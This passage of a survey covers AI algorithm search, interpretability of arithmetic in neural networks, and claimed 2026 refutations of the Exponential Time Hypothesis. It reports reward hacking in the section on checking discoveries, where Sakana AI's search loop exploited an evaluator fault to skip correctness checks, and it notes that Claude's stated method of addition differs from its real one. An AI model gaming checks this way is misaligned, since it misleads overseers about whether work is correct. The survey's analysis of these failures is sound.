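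Cunningham and colleagues consider present conditions, in which people still do much of the research. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Their condition for acceleration without more people or computing power is

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from the past relation between computing power and index scores. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, since research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Research effort must then rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each point. Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive while its models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the required 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's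 estimate is very likely too high.

So this model suggests that AI progress is not yet self-accelerating, though the margin is thin. With a return to research of 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8%, but this comparison is rough because Ho and Whitfill measured research effort differently. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, because later models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. The two sets of estimates are compatible, since one describes research with AI as an assistant and the other describes research done without people.

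### Objections and replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack sufficient support. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth (f below 1) a strong assumption. They add that in natural finite systems, friction usually slows such growth long before it becomes infinite.

The history of research supports this doubt. In fields from agriculture to computer chips, steady progress has required ever more researchers. The usual reply is that AI systems would serve as the additional researchers in AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so this capacity would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor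 of ten either way, and it assumes that systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's. It supports the reply on the number of researchers, but 20 million researchers may hinder one another, and the formulas come from economies that grew by a few percent a year.

They would also need computers for their experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that self-improvement will stall if research labour and computing power are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, like cooks and ovens. Their attempt to measure this was inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think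 that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest models. But they add that researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from small ones, and that AI might get better at this, though nobody knows how far the approach can go.

Uneven progress could also stop the process. Suppose two parts of training each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that part to zero, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at and then progress stalls until the other parts improve. Automating the remaining tasks faster would overcome this obstacle, but there is little data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

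The lack of evaluators is the objection most closely tied to the mathematics at the start of this section. Levin search needs a quick check, a Gödel machine needs a utility function, and a system that learns from its own output needs outside information about the quality of that output. Much recent progress in AI came from training on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can verify the answer. Ord warns that performance may plateau where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that when the check is only a substitute for the real aim, performance on that aim can fall while the system optimizes the check, even if the system's goals do not change.

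Chan and colleagues reply that AI research is unusually well placed because an agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the result is better. This is a reason to expect fast progress in AI research itself, more than in subjects such as biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, because a fixed test can become too easy or reward cheating. A new evaluator replaces an old one only after being checked against known correct answers that no evaluator controls. The method works where such answers exist, but a prediction about which line of research will matter most in five years can't be checked until those years have passed.

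## Studies of the procedures inside trained networks

Training produces a long list of numbers, and nobody can simply read an algorithm off it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover one by looking for patterns in a network's weights and in the values it computes, then proposing a procedure that would explain them. They test the proposal by altering parts of the network and checking whether the output changes as predicted. This test is the most important step, because anyone who studies millions of numbers for long enough will find patterns that the network does not use.

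### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the founding result on this question. It explains how a one-layer transformer does modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37.

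There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorized answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The network could not have memorized answers for pairs it had never seen, so it must have learned a more general method.

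The method starts by placing each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, which the network represents by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the horizontal and vertical position of a point. Here w is 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle k times. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. As a function of a, each cosine or sine is a wave. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, but the network has only sines and cosines to work with. According to Nanda and colleagues, it combines them as in these identities from trigonometry:

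cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last stage gives every possible answer c a score on each circle:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only for the correct c. The network adds up the scores from the five circles and picks the highest total. If all five count equally (in the real network they differ somewhat), three of the candidates for 100 + 50 score as follows:

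| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The numbers 37 and 45 are hard to tell apart on the first circle, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn, but the total separates them easily.

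### Testing the account by removing parts

Nanda and colleagues first checked how well these formulas fit. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and 433 of its 512 neurons closely follow waves of a single frequency. A good fit is only suggestive evidence, so they also replaced the output of the 433 neurons with values calculated from fitted formulas. Accuracy did not change, and the error score rose by only 3%.

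Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much larger. Keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%, which suggests that most of what the account doesn't cover was noise and not a second method. The last stage reads the result from ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each circle. When only those ten directions were removed, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

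Similar measurements during training showed that the method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorized answers. So a network can contain most of a general procedure before its test scores improve.

### Whether similar networks learn the same procedure

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported that some used a different procedure. They called the method described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies towards 8, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and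 every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum.

This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. So the network uses several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. Small changes in the network's settings or starting weights could change which method it learned. The most important setting was how freely the network could vary its attention, meaning how much it draws on each input.

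McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, remainders together identify a number. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Similarly, each circle gives high scores to a set of candidates, and only the right answer scores highly on every circle.

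In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found the same disc of midpoints in the networks thought to use the Clock as in those that use the Pizza, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were wrong about how their network combines the two points, but their findings about the circles and how the network reads off the answer would be unaffected.

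This dispute is partly about how much detail to count when deciding whether two procedures are the same. The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues are a clearer case of different procedures, because only one of the two methods works on longer lists. In modular addition, both sides agree that the networks calculate with waves on circles, although nobody programmed them to.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

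Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds numbers. Single neurons in such a model often take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the network, with 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a recognizable idea. The researchers then mapped which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

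For 36 + 59, the map shows two parallel paths. One approximates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other adds only the last digits, using a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5, without any step that corresponds to carrying.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that it learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors. An explanation like this is poor evidence of how a model reached an answer. A model can, however, use steps that it writes down before answering. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language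 Models* (2026) found that, in a test with 100 addition problems, one version of a model was right 19% of the time when given the first two-thirds of its own written reasoning and 89% when given all of it. The last third may contain the answer, though.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a list of scientific references, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model has a reusable procedure and did not just memorize the answer to 36 + 59.

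### Months and weekdays in Llama

The most detailed account from 2026 is *Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, which studies how the open model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle, although it represents the months in one.

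They showed this by transplanting activity from one calculation into another. When they took the relevant values from the middle of the network during 6 + 8 and inserted them into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted values from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. These transplants gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never produced the name of a month. For many of the month questions that the model got wrong, the transplanted value was the correct sum, so the mistake came in converting it to a month.

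The layer that does the adding relies mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that represent the sum on circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, which suit decimal numbers. The model also uses these groups to answer questions about weekdays and hours. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to wrong answers next to the correct one.

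*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns against calling this "the" addition circuit, because it consists of several computations that give a clear answer only when combined. The same was true of the five circles in the small network.

Networks also learn procedures for tasks other than explicit arithmetic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a language model determines where to break a line of text. The model tracks its position in the current line and compares it with the width of earlier lines to estimate how many characters remain. It then checks whether the predicted next word will fit.

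### Causing a procedure and knowing it

People chose the layout, data and training method of all these networks, so a defender of Lovelace's objection can say that people indirectly created the procedures. There is good evidence for this. People had to add weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, or something similar before the networks of Nanda and colleagues would grok modular addition. Zhong and colleagues changed what a network learned by adjusting its attention.

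But people can cause a procedure without knowing what it is. A plant breeder who selects the sweetest apples changes the genes of later trees and may know nothing about genes. Nanda and colleagues wrote their training code, but it still took a lot of manual work afterwards to discover how their network added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its work on Claude, likewise describes the model's strategies as inscrutable to its developers when training ends.

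Claude's training data includes many written explanations of the school method for addition, and Claude can recite that method. But training produced a different procedure in its weights, and Claude uses that one to add.

None of this shows that a network has invented new mathematics. The trigonometric identities are centuries old, and a mathematician could have built the small network's procedure by hand. People know much more about modular addition networks now than when they first trained them, but this knowledge doesn't change what caused the networks' procedures. Developers can be responsible for a procedure because they caused it, but they need to know how it works to predict what it will do with an unusual input.

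### How much researchers have reverse-engineered

Full accounts exist only for small networks with narrow tasks. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* that they fully verified a transformer that adds multi-digit whole numbers, including its handling of rare cases. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) calls the algorithm for modular addition fully reverse-engineered, although researchers in the dispute over the Clock still disagree about one of the algorithm's steps.

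The same paper explains that modular multiplication had looked much messier because earlier researchers had searched for the waves that suit addition. A mathematical tool suited to multiplication revealed a simple method, so a network can look tangled because researchers are using the wrong tool. The network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5.

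Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, automated part of the work. They first translate a small transformer into an equivalent but enormous program, then remove the parts that have little effect on the output. They count the result as faithful if it gives the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. For networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, this often produced short, readable programs for tasks such as copying or counting brackets. The method failed on networks that did not. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on more entangled mechanisms that do not resemble programs, so some trained networks may not contain a compact algorithm.

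Explanations of how large models work are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their maps describe the replacement model, which reproduces Claude imperfectly, so they had to confirm the main steps by intervening in Claude itself. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and three kinds of cyclic question. They do not know how the model turns 14 into February, and they probably missed some neurons, since most of the remaining errors came from sums of two large numbers.

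*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also describes two attempts to change how a model carries digits by altering its internal activity. Neither supported a simple account of how the model carries, but the model may still have held the carry information in a form that these interventions did not reach.

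## Experiments in which AI searches for new algorithms

Algorithm search produces ordinary programs that people can read, run and check, whereas a trained network's procedures are hard to read from its weights. Once checked, these programs are some of the best evidence that AI can generate algorithms.

### The search loop

Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used algorithm search on a puzzle about filling a grid with ones and zeros. The aim is to use as many ones as possible without letting any three rows and three columns have ones at all nine places where they cross. A 3 by 3 grid can hold at most 8 ones, because it has only one combination of three rows and three columns, which needs only one zero. An 11 by 21 grid has 219,450 such combinations. Mathematicians call the largest possible number of ones for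 a given grid size a Zarankiewicz number, and for many sizes they know only an upper limit.

The loop works like this:

1. People supply a starting program, which outputs a grid with only a few ones.
2. The loop picks a program from its archive, using the scores to choose. At first the archive contains only the starting program.
3. A language model rewrites the program.
4. A computer runs the new version, which outputs two grids.
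5. The evaluator scores both. If the first grid breaks the rule, it earns −1. Otherwise it earns one point for every one it contains, doubled if it equals the best total so far and quadrupled if it beats it. The second grid may break the rule, and earns up to half a point for breaking it less often than chance would predict.
6. The new program goes into the archive with its score, and the next round starts.

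The multipliers create a strong incentive to set a new record. If the best total so far is 115, a valid first grid with 114 ones earns 114 points, one with 115 earns 230, and one with 116 earns 464.

Bhan and colleagues ran at least 300 rounds for each of 51 grid sizes, using Google and Anthropic models whose weights stayed fixed. Each size cost less than $30. For three sizes, including 11 by 21, the loop found a grid that reached the known upper limit, which settled the exact value. It produced new lower bounds for another 41. Mathematicians already knew the exact values for the remaining seven sizes, and the loop matched only four of them. Bhan and colleagues think many of the 41 new bounds may be the best possible, but the loop's failure to match three known values suggests that others are not.

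They also published the seven programs that reached an exact value. Two of them do little more than print a stored grid. The grid is a real mathematical result, but a program like this is an algorithm only in a trivial sense.

### From genetic programming to FunSearch

Researchers ran loops like this long before language models existed. In genetic programming, a computer keeps a pool of programs, changes some at random and combines parts of others. For example, if one program calculates x × x + 1 and another calculates 3 × (x − 2), replacing the 1 in the first with the bracket from the second gives x × x + (x − 2). An evaluator then scores the new programs, and the best ones stay in the pool. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) lists successes of such methods in scheduling and in finding formulas that fit data. But people had to write the rules for changing programs, and good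 rules were hard to design. A language model has learned from a great deal of code, so its changes are much more likely to make sense. Levin search has no such guidance, so it has to try every short program.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) used a neural network to search for ways of multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). It treated the search as a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table that encodes the matrix multiplication, and each move subtracts a pattern corresponding to one multiplication of two numbers. When only zeros remain, the list of moves is a correct algorithm, and fewer moves mean a higher score. AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49. It works only in arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0.

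AlphaDev (2023) found its sorting programs by playing a similar game with processor instructions. FunSearch (2023) instead used a language model to propose changes. Its most famous result concerns cap sets in eight dimensions, where each point has eight coordinates and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. For example, the 256 points that use only 0 and 1 form a cap set, because no coordinate can have three different values, so three points on a line would have to be identical. Mathematicians had found a cap set of 496 points, and FunSearch found one of 512.

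FunSearch searched a much smaller space than all possible programs. People wrote a program that adds points one at a time and skips any that would complete a line. FunSearch changed only the function that sets the order in which the program tries points, and the evaluator counted the points in the finished set.

The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 4 of 140 independent runs found this result. At that rate, ten runs of FunSearch would have about a 25% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take about 100 runs. Peran and colleagues call this a reproducibility problem. It hardly matters for the cap set itself, since one success is enough and anyone can check the points, but a report that mentioned only the best run would make FunSearch look far more reliable than it was.

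### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, in May 2025. FunSearch changed a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts by small models. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of attempts by larger models.

AlphaEvolve used two of Google's language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, produced most of the candidate programs, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. A model received the current program, several earlier ones with their scores, and any background the user added. It replied with edits, each giving a piece of code from the current program and its replacement. Users marked which parts of the program the models could change.

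The program database has to keep the search from settling too early on one kind of program. If it always gave the models the highest-scoring program, it would soon fill with slight variations of one early success. AlphaEvolve's database combines two older ideas. It keeps the best program of each kind, even if another kind scores higher, and lets several populations of programs develop separately.

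The user writes the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can give each candidate easy tests first and move on to tests that need more computing only if the candidate does well, so bad programs use little computing time. Testing a promising candidate can use about 100 hours of computing. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system to test whether they were all necessary. On the matrix problem, results were clearly worse without the evolving archive, without background information in the prompt, or with only a small model. These comparisons used averages of three runs, which is few for a method that depends so much on luck.

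They then tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, some of them suggested by the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%, which leaves about 5% where it did worse. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) adds that most of the experiments took only hours to set up. Many of the improvements are small:

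- In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping. The record had been 592.
- In a problem by Paul Erdős about overlapping sets of numbers, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.
- It packed a set of small hexagons into a larger one with an edge of 3.942 instead of 4.

Most of these results are objects rather than algorithms. To find them, AlphaEvolve usually developed search programs and gave each program a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Early programs made large gains from a poor starting object, and later ones specialized in tiny adjustments. Novikov and colleagues think people would have trouble designing such a sequence of programs by hand. But each program suited only one stage of one problem, so it has little use afterwards.

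Results on selected problems are also hard to generalize. Every problem needed an evaluator that could score answers automatically, which Novikov and colleagues say rules out tasks that require manual experiments. Peran and colleagues add that outsiders cannot repeat AlphaEvolve's work on Google's own systems, though anyone can check the mathematical objects it found.

### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices

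AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices. The answer has 16 numbers, each the sum of four products, so the method taught in school takes 64 multiplications.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to save some of them. Let the first of two 2 by 2 matrices have the rows a, b and c, d, and the second e, f and g, h. The top right number in the answer is af + bh. Strassen calculates it as

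a(f − h) + (a + b)h

This also takes two multiplications, but he reuses a(f − h) for the bottom right number and (a + b)h for the top left. Reusing products lets him compute all four numbers with seven multiplications instead of the eight in the school method. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 by 2 matrix whose entries are 2 by 2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

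Saving one multiplication matters because the method works on blocks too. A 16 by 16 matrix is a 4 by 4 arrangement of 4 by 4 blocks, so it takes 48 × 48 multiplications, and the saving grows with each level. If a method needs M multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices, it needs about n^(log M / log 4) for n by n matrices:

| Size | School method | Strassen | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 64 | 49 | 48 |
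| 16 by 16 | 4,096 | 2,401 | 2,304 |
| 4,096 by 4,096 | 68.7 billion | 13.8 billion | 12.2 billion |
| Exponent of n | 3 | 2.807 | 2.792 |

AlphaEvolve rewrote a search program, which then found this method. People supplied the original, a standard program that starts with random numbers and adjusts them until they encode a correct multiplication method. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve rewrote how the program starts, how it adjusts the numbers and how it measures error. For example, it added random noise to widen the search and a penalty that pulled the numbers towards whole and half values. The evaluator rounded the numbers to such values, so a successful method is exactly correct. The same approach beat the lowest known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes and equalled it for others, including 3 by 3.

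Novikov and colleagues call the 48 the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. The qualifier matters because AlphaTensor already had 47 in two-number arithmetic. A footnote in the Novikov paper mentions other methods that use fewer than 49 multiplications but do not work on blocks. Abraham Waksman published one with 46 in 1970. It relies on xy = yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so nobody can apply it level by level. For matrices of any size, mathematicians have had methods with much lower exponents for decades, and the best are now below 2.38, but those methods save work only on matrices far too large for any computer.

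The new method also had a practical drawback, because it uses complex numbers and one complex multiplication takes at least three ordinary ones. For matrices of real numbers, it would therefore be slower than Strassen's at any realistic size. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted it into a version with 48 multiplications and no complex numbers. AlphaEvolve was still the first to get below 49 with a method that works on blocks and in ordinary arithmetic, but headlines that said it had beaten a 56-year-old record for matrix multiplication were overstated.

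### Agents that run the search themselves

In AlphaEvolve, people designed the rule that decides which earlier programs the model sees. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) leaves that decision to the AI. The system gives a coding agent a problem and a database of every idea and program it has tried. The agent decides what to look up and when to submit a candidate, runs its own experiments and writes its own tools. A separate server scores each candidate and reports how many submissions remain. After a while the agent writes down what it has learned and stops, and a new agent continues with the same database but without the old agent's reasoning. This keeps costs down and makes it easier to abandon a bad idea.

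The choice of search rule is a weakness of the older systems. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison of 30 fixed rules in which none reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems. On 11 standard tasks, their agent matched or beat every earlier system that used the same language model. Its programs would also have won seven past programming contests. That comparison favors the agent, because the contests were already over and the model's training data may have included discussions of good solutions.

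In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that follows the scientific method: it states a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes code, runs it and compares the result with the prediction. The agent wrote a program for finding short recurring patterns in DNA that outperformed a standard tool and ran 11 times as fast. Smith then published a test plan and tested which parts of the process had helped. Seven of ten versions of the process did no better than asking the same model for many separate solutions and keeping the best. The full scientific method did worse than this simpler approach and used seven to eight times as much text.

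Smith concludes that such agents only sample, select and remix what training put into their weights. The results don't quite support this, because the winning version was also a loop, though a very simple one that showed the model the problem and its last attempt. The experiment is therefore better evidence against elaborate procedures than against learning from feedback. It also covers mainly one kind of problem, on which a single good attempt may come close to the best possible score. Novikov and colleagues found that the archive helped a lot on matrix multiplication, where a first attempt is far from a record. Still, researchers should compare a search loop with repeated attempts by the same model before crediting the loop with a discovery, and few papers include that comparison.

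### Checking a claimed discovery

A claimed new algorithm counts as a discovery only if it is correct and new. Whether it is useful and how much of it came from people are separate questions.

Correctness is easiest to establish when the result is a finite object. Any two points of a cap set determine the third point on their line, so checking FunSearch's 512-point set means checking 130,816 pairs. A program that has to work on every possible input is harder to verify, because tests cover only some inputs. A search loop makes this worse because it generates thousands of programs and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it is likely to find any fault in the evaluator and build on it.

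In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, a search loop that writes programs for graphics chips, had made common AI operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside programmers tried the published code, and one found that a supposedly much faster program was about three times slower. The system had found a fault in how the evaluator handled memory, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. Apparently these programs reused the correct answer that a reference program had left in memory instead of calculating it. Sakana AI apologized, withdrew the claims and said it would revise its paper.

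Nobody at the company had intended to cheat, and the loop had done what its evaluator rewarded. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier research also gave credit to programs that cheated, and they corrected those evaluators before using them. Their agent cannot reach the evaluator, which runs behind the server on a different machine or in a different process. This protects the evaluator's code but does not correct a badly chosen test. A useful precaution is to have someone else write a second evaluator and run the winning program on new inputs.

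Novelty is harder to check than correctness. A language model is trained on much of the published literature, so it may reproduce a known method in a form its developers do not recognize. The agents in Smith's tests could also search the web, though they made few searches, mostly for known DNA patterns and standard algorithms. When AlphaEvolve matches a known record, it is hard to tell whether it found the solution itself or reproduced it from training data. A result that beats every published one cannot be a simple copy, but the idea behind it may still be old. Experts have to look for earlier work under other names and conditions, as they did with the 1970 method that uses 46 multiplications. Rediscovery is still evidence of ability if the answer was not in the training data, but outsiders rarely have access to that data.

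An algorithm's usefulness depends on what people will do with it. AlphaDev's sorting program is correct and short, but slower than a simple alternative in Neri's timings. The cap set has no obvious application but is still a contribution to mathematics.

The human contribution can be large even when no person wrote or edited the final program. The exact Zarankiewicz values required both a grid with 116 ones and a proof that no grid has 117, and people had already supplied the proof. Bhan and colleagues also told the model to avoid programs that relied only on random search. In the matrix experiment, Novikov and colleagues got better results for some sizes when they added their own ideas to the starting program. A fair report would list such help along with the result, since "AI discovered" can mean anything from a model solving a problem alone to one filling in a missing function.

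### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The boldest claims of 2026 concern an algorithm that a search loop with a timer would almost certainly have thrown away.

In a problem called 3-SAT, there are n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule mentions at most three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on". The question is whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying all settings takes 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 switches. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. In the formulation that *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives, some constant c above zero exists such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in

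2^(cn) steps,

apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. An algorithm that took 2^(n/10) steps would be a huge advance, but the hypothesis could still be true with a smaller c. To refute it, someone has to get below 2^(cn) for every c, however small.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had done this. Both claim a running time of about

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

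where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. It shrinks extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, it is 0.71 for a million switches and still 0.36 for 10^100.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. There are three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3", and five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. Because switch 2 appears in both rules, the problem does not split into independent parts, which would be much faster to solve. The method therefore adds a parameter T and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. When T is 0, this is the original problem. When T is 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits. Three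 settings of switches 1 and 2 obey the first rule, and one setting of switch 3 obeys the second, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3.

For other values of T, the count has no direct meaning, but it always lies on the line 5 − 2T. The method finds the line's height at T = 1, which is 3, and its slope, −2. Following the line back to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the answer to the original problem. With many switches, the line becomes a more complicated curve, and most of the difficulty is in finding enough dial positions where the problem splits well. OpenAI's stronger bound comes from a different method, in an appendix.

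Both companies published their proofs in ordinary prose and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof covers a slightly weaker bound that would still refute ETH. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) notes that people still have to check that the formal statement means what was intended, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

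Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organize an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted ETH for years. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described the question as still open on November 7. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) already treats the hypothesis as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still refers to preprints that "claim to refute" it. Machine-checked proofs from two companies make a simple error unlikely, so the refutation is probably right, but it should not count as established until the reviewers have finished.

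Even if the result is right, it won't help anyone solve real problems faster. OpenAI's paper does not give the constant C. Dias and Lima calculate that if C were 2, the general bound would beat trying every setting only above about 10^32 switches, and if C were 3, only above about 10^126. They also worked out the constants in the stronger proof. For problems with a limited number of rules per switch, it guarantees a gain only if the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, and no computer could store a problem that large. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) similarly concludes, in a simplified model, that no algorithm of that type gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches. An evaluator that timed candidates on real inputs would have had no reason to keep either algorithm, because only a proof can show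 that they are better.

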